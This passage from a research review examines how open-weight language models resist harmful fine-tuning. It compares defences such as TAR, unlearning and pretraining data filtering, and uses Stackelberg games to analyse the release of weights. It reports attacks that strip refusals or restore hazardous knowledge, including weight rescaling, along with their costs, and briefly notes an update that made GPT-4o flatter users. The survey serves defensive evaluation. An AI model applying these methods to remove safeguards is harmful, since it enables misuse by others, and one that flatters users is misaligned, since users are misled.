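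The choice of judge also affected TAR's results. With a small model trained to grade harmful answers as the judge, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. This difference of 0.35 is much larger than the worst-case difference of 0.12, although averaging over attacks favours a defence that stops some of them.

### How much did a stronger attack matter?

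Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack, limited to 64 steps and training data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B defended with Booster, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with a version of TAR. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, so a developer who tested only the weaker attack could have reported that Booster almost solved the problem.

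In that experiment the attacker gained mainly from more training steps and more harmful data, since Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings in both cases. Another experiment separates the effect of a wider search from that of more data. Over 70 trials on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best LoRA attacks with 64 harmful examples scored about 0.63. Adding more optimisers to the search did not help, while raising the number of examples to 3,000 lifted the best scores to about 0.70. A wider search therefore helps little if the new options are no better than the old ones, but it can still defeat a defence that depends on one setting, as when a gentler learning-rate schedule broke TAR.

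Without added defences, larger models were no harder to attack. With 64 harmful examples and 30 trials, LoRA raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's to 0.83.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which retrains only neurons linked to safety) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

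CTRL rewrites training data into a cleaner form. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same mix of data without the rewriting, it scored only 3%, so the capability loss seen with CTRL came from the data or the training settings. Without that comparison, a tester would have attributed the loss to the defence.

### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench examines refusals, and it reports the state of a model at the end of each attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead follow knowledge restriction through an attack. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and measure it every 100. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and combine the results into a single number, the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

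$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far and $T$ is the length of the attack. The published definition leaves out the division by $T$, but the published scores are all below 0.4, which is possible only if the division is included. Dividing by $T$ makes the TRI the average height of the curve.

The table illustrates this with three invented models, giving safety times capability at each measurement. All start with a safety of 0.75, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions, and a capability of 0.60. In the first, safety holds for 300 steps and then fails. In the second, it fails within 100 steps. The third self-destructs, so safety holds but capability falls to 0.25.

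| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late failure | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Early failure | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Self-destruction | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The last column is calculated by averaging each pair of neighbouring measurements and then averaging the five results. The first two models end in the same state, so a test at step 500 alone would give them the same score. The TRI gives the first model a much higher score because it resists longer, and this is the main reason to use the TRI.

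The third model has the lowest score even though its defence worked as its developer intended. The TRI penalises lost capability regardless of when the loss occurs. This is appropriate for capability already lost at release, which affects every user, but a loss after an attack affects the attacker. The TRI therefore suits anchoring defences but underrates self-destruction defences.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models by their average TRI over four attacks. The TAR model came last with 0.145 (they also give 0.161 in their text), and Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which had no added defence, came first with 0.358. Across the attacks, TAR's safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model got about 8% of the WMDP questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that picked letters at random would get more of both the WMDP and the capability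 questions right, and its TRI would be about 0.19. The TAR model probably often failed to give a readable answer, which the safety measure counts as a success.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. A model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to stay safe anyway, scored 0.321. Dahlgren and Muhamed compared it with an undefended model that scored 0.316 and came from a slightly later release, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. Changing the attack's batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the 0.005 gap between the two models. With only 100 questions per test, each accuracy figure also has a sampling error of up to five points.

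### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps?

Developers tend to report stronger resistance than outside testers find. In their review of the evidence, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps in other researchers' tests.

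Those two figures have different units. Ten thousand examples take 1,250 steps at eight examples per step but only 156 at 64 per step, so the two claims could describe the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues make the contrast look starker by restating both figures in steps. The choice of unit can even reverse which of two attacks looks longer. The 3,375-step attacks by Zloczower and colleagues processed 27,000 examples, counting repeats, while a 500-step attack with 64 examples per step processes 32,000.

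The disagreement is still real, because it also appears when testers attack the same model, as Qi and colleagues did with RepNoise and TAR. It arises partly because developers usually test against attacks close to those they trained for. According to Casper and colleagues, even the training methods that simulate attackers cover only a narrow class of attacks.

The number of training steps an attack needs also depends on how the developer has written down the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple change to a 6.9-billion-weight model. The developer divides one matrix in each attention layer by 24 and multiplies another by 24, so the two changes cancel out. As in SpecDef, this rescaling affects gradient descent but not what the model writes.

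After this change, an attacker typically needed 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions in the training data. The model had lost no knowledge, and the attacker could have undone the change without any training. The experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent, and the effect may differ with an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales gradients.

Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish resistance to one attack from resistance to a family of attacks. A model resists a family only until the fastest attack in it succeeds. If one attack needs 500 training steps and another needs 40, the model resists the family for 40 steps. The family can include attacks that rescale the weights before fine-tuning.

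A defence that takes thousands of fine-tuning steps to break may still not deter attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether collecting the training data would be a serious obstacle.

### What should a durability test vary and report?

A tester should let the attack run until harmfulness stops rising, then double its length as a check. If the longer attack does better, the original test was too short. The tester should also vary the number of distinct harmful examples and their source separately from the number of steps, and report the attack budget in steps, examples, tokens and compute so that readers can compare the test with others.

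The search should cover the learning rate and its schedule, the optimiser, the loss, and both LoRA and full-parameter training, with the same number of trials for every model. Casper and colleagues would also include changes that need little or no training, such as deleting some weights or merging two models. They note that nobody yet knows which settings a tester can safely skip, and testing all of them would take too much computation. Even with a fixed attack, the 72-run experiment, including the undefended comparisons, took 324,000 training steps and required evaluating about two million model responses.

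Evaluations need several random seeds to show both the worst result and the spread. The PATCHER evaluation used five. After the Toxic-DPO attack, PATCHER beat plain safety training on AdvBench by about 5 points. This is weak evidence that PATCHER helped, because the standard deviation across seeds for plain safety training was 6.2 points. After the BeaverTails attack, the difference was 38 points and the standard deviations were below 5.

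Every attack also needs a comparison with an undefended model under the same settings, as Zloczower and colleagues recommend. The CTRL result is a reason to add a model trained on the defence's data without the defence. Testers should report capability scores separately at release and after the attack, and at least one test should require written answers. An attack should count as successful only if the model keeps a fixed minimum capability, which should be the same for all models so that damage from the defence itself doesn't lower the standard.

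Because the search picks the most harmful of many trials, some of its apparent success will be luck. Testers can correct for this by choosing the best attack on one set of requests and measuring its success on another, ideally with a second judge.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

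## Is missing knowledge harder to restore than a refusal is to remove?

Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing a refusal, because the attacker has to supply the information itself instead of only changing whether the model answers. Refusing is one behavior that covers thousands of requests, but training a model on how one virus spreads doesn't teach it how another does.

This reasoning depends on the knowledge being gone. Unlearning after pretraining often trains the model not to use facts that remain in its weights, so an attacker only has to undo that behavior. TAR was better at restricting knowledge than at preserving refusals, but fine-tuning on harmless text alone restored much of the restricted knowledge.

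### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

Suppose a developer says that a model no longer knows whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of what this would mean. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

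$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights after unlearning should look no different from how they would have looked if the true answer had been 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger use a practical test. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and apply unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts and test it on another 157. Because the training facts don't reveal the test facts, any large improvement on the test facts must come from knowledge still in the weights.

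They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the test recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method. Guessing accounts for part of that figure. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, or about four fifths of its margin above guessing. That would still mean most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

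Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays of invented people and then tried to remove that knowledge with unlearning. These birthdays were harder to recover than facts from pretraining, so tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them may overstate how well unlearning works.

### Ten harmless examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared refusal training and unlearning on the same hazardous knowledge. The researchers tested three safeguards on Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model. One was refusal training with DPO, and the other two were the unlearning methods RMU and NPO, the second of which makes hazardous answers less probable. They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous material. To detect knowledge behind a refusal, they took the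 answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

| WMDP biosecurity accuracy (%) | Before fine-tuning | After ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.4 | |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 |

The ten examples restored 80% of the accuracy lost to refusal training, 66% of that lost to NPO and 92% of that lost to RMU. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered fully. RMU's one advantage was that Łucki and colleagues could read far fewer correct answers from its intermediate layers than from those of the refusal-trained model.

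Other researchers have found the same kind of recovery. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuning on harmless public articles raised one unlearned model's average score on the forgotten material from 1.27 to 6.2. Some of that gain could be new learning if the articles cover related topics. A fairer test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data, because harmless fine-tuning should not help the retrained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes this comparison and reports that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten content.

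Hidden knowledge isn't always easy to reach without training, however. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), four other recovery strategies, including jailbreak prompts, failed on a 6-billion-weight model. That resistance would help a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune them.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Refusal safeguards can fail even without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tried two simple attacks of this kind on models protected by TAR's refusal version and by SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. (One TAR model was an exception, since it already fulfilled 29% of the requests in one test before any attack.)

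An attack counts as successful here if at least one of up to 96 variants worked on a given request, which favors the attacker. But ten variants, chosen in advance using other requests, still achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average.

SEAM damages the model only when an attacker follows the gradient of the harmful loss, and these attacks don't use that gradient. After one such attack, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker got a compliant model with its abilities nearly intact.

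Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called ART, which adds one of the attacks to the training objective. At each update, the developer applies several versions of the attack, keeps the most damaging one, and adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less probable after that attack. ART uses the same first-order approximation as TAR. Its simulated attacker is closer to a best response in one respect, because ART searches for the worst version while TAR averages over its attackers. However, ART searches only a very small set of versions.

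The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Added safeguard | After fine-tuning (%) | After an attack without fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against the attack it simulated but, on its own, did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR improved both figures, but about two thirds of harmful requests still succeeded without fine-tuning. On a smaller model with no other safeguard, ART also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

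TAR's resistance varied widely between experiments. The attack without fine-tuning succeeded against TAR 83% of the time here, but only 26% of the time in a separate experiment with the same base model and collection of requests. Differences in how Kuo and colleagues trained the two TAR models may explain the gap.

They conclude that a robust safeguard for open weights will probably have to remove the harmful knowledge. The relearning experiments suggest that such knowledge is very hard to remove once a model has learned it.

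### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead keep the hazardous text out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed in how much text about biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The second uses a small classifier to check the remaining documents and rejects those it labels hazardous. The whole process took less than 1% of the training compute.

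O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger version that skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, about 8% of the main training text. Much of that text was harmless, but they saw no decline in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

*Deep Ignorance* measured hazardous knowledge more carefully than most papers do. On the standard WMDP biosecurity test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing.

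For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP's forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, with two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs. For comparison, they also attacked two safeguards added after pretraining. One was circuit breaking, the approach behind the Representation Rerouting defence in TAR's refusal tests, and the other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards. The comparison left out TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate to train.

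Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change how much hazardous knowledge the filtered models had. This is the best evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, while the other methods hide it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they still taught the models how biologists write and which answers sound plausible.

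### What it costs to teach the model

Filtering makes an attack longer, but computing time is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about 10 hours on a single H200 processor and costs $50. They treat 10,000 steps as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost performance.

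The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A determined attacker might spend much less, since that figure covers writing careful test questions as well as collecting papers. Nobody has measured how a hazardous dataset's quality affects an attack's success.

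Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the missing data is easy to obtain. They used protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as a language model predicts words. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights after removing viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, from the training data. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model.

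Filtering whole documents also misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, restoring performance on medical text after token filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, much less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

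Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. Every 50 pretraining steps, their method takes one step that makes medical text less probable. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a model with about 1 billion weights match an unfiltered one.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
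| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. These budgets are also much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably partly because of how Glarou and Jaggi measure recovery. They stop counting when the model predicts medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does. A model can get partway there by learning how such articles are written, whereas answering expert questions requires the facts. On medical questions, the model with suppression still did worse than the filtered one after a longer attack of about 16 million tokens.

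### Does filtering improve with scale?

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that small models gain mostly general language skills from any text, while larger models also learn more subject-specific knowledge and so lose more when a subject is filtered out.

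It is less clear whether an attacker also needs more data for larger models. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, a fixed sample of about half a million tokens restored less of the missing ability in larger models, and in the protein experiments recovery was harder in larger models. But Glarou and Jaggi's attacker needed slightly fewer tokens against document filtering in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 113 million. All of these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models.

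Filtering also depends on finding the hazardous text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the filtered models performed on the removed subjects as if they had received 85% of the normal training. Their own method directs each hazardous subject into a separate part of the network, which the developer could delete before releasing the weights. It reduced the figure to 60%.

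### Information in the prompt, and harms that need none

An attacker can also paste the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well, but adding circuit breaking prevented this. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than either method alone. None of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because someone who can find the passage could read it without the model.

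None of these studies applied TAR to a filtered model, and Glarou and Jaggi leave even a comparison with TAR to later work. Combining the two seems worth testing, because filtering would remove the hidden knowledge that harmless fine-tuning recovered from TAR-trained models.

Filtering works less well against harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier projects in which removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without special information. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* provides some support. It used attacks that don't involve fine-tuning on several models, including one whose developers had built safety into pretraining, and found that harmful responses increased substantially.

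Even for knowledge, the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole scientific fields but not for some narrower topics, and that one attempt to use it on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish enough detail to show why. Casper and colleagues also consider cybersecurity an open question, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

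Leaving knowledge out of a model gives the attacker more work than any safeguard added later when the harm is biological weapons, and probably when it is another harm that requires rare technical knowledge. Most of that work is finding good data, so the advantage shrinks where the data is public. An ordinary model already has enough knowledge to help with harassment, simple scams or propaganda, so the developer has little to rely on except refusals, which fine-tuning on a few examples can remove.

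A developer can use both safeguards together. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions, and the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. The document-filtered model did much worse and declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

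## What do the failures show about committing first?

A developer who combines every available safeguard still has to publish the weights before any attacker responds. Moving first is an advantage in many games. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a small game in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

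| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. But if the leader visibly commits to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. A promise to play Down wouldn't work, because the leader would want to switch to Up afterwards. The leader can do even better by committing to probabilities. If the leader commits to playing Down 51% of the time, Right is still the follower's best response, and the leader averages 2.49.

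Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that this advantage is general in two-player games, where a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as when both players choose at once. They assume that the follower always plays a best response, so the leader has to predict that response to benefit. If the leader commits to Down and the follower plays Left anyway, the leader gets 0, which is worse than not committing. Von Stengel and Zamir also find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, and an open release involves many attackers as well as rival developers.

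Conitzer's leader gains because the players' interests partly agree. Both prefer Right once the leader has chosen Down. The interests of a developer and an attacker agree much less. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a leader who commits to the best probabilities does exactly as well as in simultaneous play. So if tampering were purely zero-sum, moving first would at best leave a developer no worse off.

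### The easier game that developers solve

In practice, developers solve an easier problem than the ideal game, in which they would choose the weights with the highest worst-case safety. Suppose a developer has two candidate models with these invented safety scores after two attacks, $s$ and $t$.

| | After $s$ | After $t$ | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
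| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

A developer who simulates only $s$ will release A, and so will one who simulates both attacks and averages the scores. The attacker then uses $t$, and safety drops to 0.1. A developer who compares the worst cases will release B and get a safety score of 0.4.

TAR's training could lead to A in several ways. Its simulated attackers are a handful of ordinary fine-tuning runs, so $t$ may not be among them. Adding $t$ may not help, because TAR's objective averages over the simulated attacks. If $t$ is one of six attacks and the other five resemble $s$, A averages 0.77 and B only 0.48. B would have the higher average only if $t$ had more than 57% of the weight.

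The simulated runs are also short. If $t$ is $s$ continued for thousands of steps, a developer who stops at step 64 won't see the drop. In practice, the developer also changes one model through many small updates rather than comparing two finished models. These updates use an approximate gradient that does not accurately capture how the released weights affect a long attack. Training could therefore miss B even with $t$ on the list and the worst case as the score.

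In this example, committing first does not hurt the developer. If the attacker had to commit to $t$ first, the developer would still choose B and get 0.4. The fall from 0.4 to 0.1 comes entirely from predicting the attacker badly. Many failures in published tests look like the same kind of error, since the successful attacks used ordinary options that a developer could have simulated, such as LoRA, harmless data or a gentler learning-rate schedule.

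That is somewhat encouraging, because developers can improve their predictions. But perhaps no useful model does well against every attack that attackers have the resources to run, and then even perfect planning would give a poor result. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

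Training the defence for longer doesn't solve the problem either because, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, the attacker chooses a budget after seeing the finished defence. They cite advice from research on adversarial examples that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Leaders who misjudge followers

Security researchers have studied what happens when a leader wrongly predicts the follower's response. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues examined the method behind software that had scheduled security patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. The method assumed that attackers know the patrol probabilities exactly and always choose the best target.

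To test this assumption, Pita and colleagues used a game in which three pirates guard eight doors, one for each airport terminal. A human player picks a door to rob and earns real money for succeeding. Players often chose doors that were not the best for them. This could hurt the guards, because a door that was only slightly worse for the robber might be much worse for the guards to lose. In one version, where players knew the exact probabilities, the theoretically optimal schedule earned the guards an average of $-2.19$ points per game, while a schedule that allowed for imperfect choices earned $-0.33$. In another version, where players' mistakes did less damage, the theoretically optimal schedule did better.

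In a zero-sum game, a follower's mistakes can only help a leader who has prepared for the best response. Pita and colleagues prove that in such games, allowing for near-optimal choices by the follower doesn't change the leader's best strategy. Tampering is close to zero-sum, so a developer who has prepared for the best attacker has little to fear from weaker ones. The problem with tamper-resistant training is that developers prepare for a weak simulated attacker and then face a stronger one.

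Pita and colleagues also prove that if the leader allows for large enough mistakes, the best schedule is the one with the highest worst-case payoff over all possible targets. A leader who knows very little about the follower should therefore plan for the worst case. Airport planners could do this because they could list all eight terminals. A developer can't list every fine-tuning attack, so a worst-case plan will cover only the attacks someone has thought of.

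### What publishing weights commits a developer to

Guards carry out a randomized patrol schedule over time, so an attacker who has learned the probabilities still doesn't know where the guards will be tomorrow. Published weights have no comparable hidden part. Conitzer explains that a leader gains nothing by choosing at random what to commit to, because the follower sees the result of the draw before acting.

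Suppose that model C has a safety of 0.9 under attack $s$ and 0.1 under attack $t$, while model D has the reverse. A developer that keeps both models on its own servers could switch between them at random. An attacker who has to choose an attack before knowing which model will answer would face an average safety of 0.5. If the developer instead publishes one of the models, even one chosen by coin toss, the attacker can examine the weights and choose the attack that reduces safety to 0.1. Unlike in the first example, the developer does worse by moving first, however well it predicts the attacker.

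A developer that publishes a model's weights fixes only the starting point for an attack. The attacker chooses every later step, and the developer can't respond by patching or recalling the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served itself, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

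A developer can publish a corrected model, but the correction reaches only people who choose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Honest users might adopt it, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old version.

The attacker's options also grow after release. If $A_{\text{now}}$ is the set of attacks that people can afford today and $A_{\text{later}}$ is the set they can afford in a few years, then for the same weights $\theta$

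$$\min_{a\in A_{\text{later}}}S(a(\theta))\;\le\;\min_{a\in A_{\text{now}}}S(a(\theta))$$

as long as today's attacks stay available. Cheaper hardware and new fine-tuning methods can lower the left-hand side, and nothing can raise it. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend more cautious capability thresholds before an open release. With a closed model, access restrictions can absorb some of the risk that an evaluation missed.

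### Does patching converge?

A developer can look for the best attack before release, add it to the simulated attackers, retrain, and repeat. In an idealised game, this works. Let $A_k$ be the list of attacks after $k$ rounds and $\theta_k$ the best weights for that list, among models that are useful enough to release. Let $v^*$ be the highest worst-case safety that any such model could achieve against the full set $A$. Then

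$$\min_{a\in A}S(a(\theta_k))\;\le\;v^*\;\le\;\min_{a\in A_k}S(a(\theta_k))$$

The left-hand side is the safety that would remain against a perfect attacker, and the right-hand side is the safety the developer measures against its own list of attacks. In the example with models A and B, a list containing only $s$ gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.9. Adding $t$ makes the developer switch to B, and both bounds become 0.4. If there are finitely many attacks, the process must end, because each round either closes the gap or adds a new attack to the list.

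This works only if the developer keeps the old attacks on the list. With models C and D, a developer who trained only against the latest successful attack would alternate between C and D forever. Keeping both attacks ends the cycling, but the worst-case safety is still 0.1. Convergence only means that the developer has found the best available model, which may still be unsafe.

For a language model, the guarantee fails at almost every step. The set of possible attacks is practically endless, nobody can be certain of finding the best one, and training doesn't find the best weights against a given list of attacks. Each attack added to the list also takes more computing time or leaves less for the others, and may make the model less useful.

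The experimental evidence is mixed. Adding switching attackers to TAR's training helped, as did refreshing PATCHER's simulated attack more often, but mostly against fine-tuning that used the same kind of loss as the simulated attacks. PATCHER's advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning loss changed.

Kuo and colleagues tested ART, a patch against a different attack, which removes refusals without fine-tuning by suppressing one direction in the model's internal activations. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, but TAR and ART together did better than TAR alone against both attacks, so adding the patch didn't reduce one vulnerability by increasing the other.

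These results suggest that patching makes real progress against attacks similar to the one patched, but much less against other kinds. Each experiment added only one kind of attack, so they can't show what would happen after ten or twenty rounds of patching against an attacker who keeps looking for new attacks.

### Making the attack too expensive

A defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. It might be enough to make an attack cost more than it is worth, or more than some other way of getting the same help. Let $c(\theta)$ be the cost of the cheapest attack that turns the released model into a useful harmful one. Let $V$ be what such a model is worth to a particular attacker, and $c_{\text{alt}}$ the cost of the best alternative. The attacker will leave the model alone if

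$$c(\theta)>\min(V,\,c_{\text{alt}})$$

The game is then no longer zero-sum, because an attacker who gives up saves money and the developer avoids the harm. A visible commitment to a strong defence can therefore help the developer by deterring the attack, much as committing to Down helped Conitzer's leader.

Qi and colleagues accept that a defence might be worth having because it requires more effort from attackers on average, even if it provides no security in the worst case. This is the strongest argument for tamper-resistant training, and it matches how testers rate safes, by how many minutes they resist attack.

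But a fifteen-minute delay protects a safe partly because someone may interrupt the burglar. An attacker with downloaded weights works in private and can take as long as necessary. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas one person who strips a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If an attack cost \$100,000 and 10,000 people used the resulting model, it would cost \$10 per user.

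As with self-destructing models, a defence prevents no harm if the attacker can use an equally capable model without one. Making attacks harder would protect the public only if most developers of comparable models adopted similar defences, or if the protected model were much more capable than the others.

Attacks are currently cheap. Even for the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion weights, estimates for a 10,000-step attack range from \$50 (Maiwald and colleagues) to about \$200, excluding the cost of data.

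Even the number of steps depends on how cleverly the attacker trains. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models on biosecurity questions for 293 steps. They also attacked the filtered model after rescaling it as described earlier. The rescaling takes one pass over the matrices, needs no data and leaves the outputs unchanged.

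| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled before the attack | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once attackers can choose how to represent the weights. That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment, which used three random seeds and a far shorter attack than the original tests. The remaining six-point gap on new questions could be chance or a real benefit of filtering. Still, the result is a good reason to treat any estimate of the effort an attack requires as specific to the attack tested, since a better method could take less.

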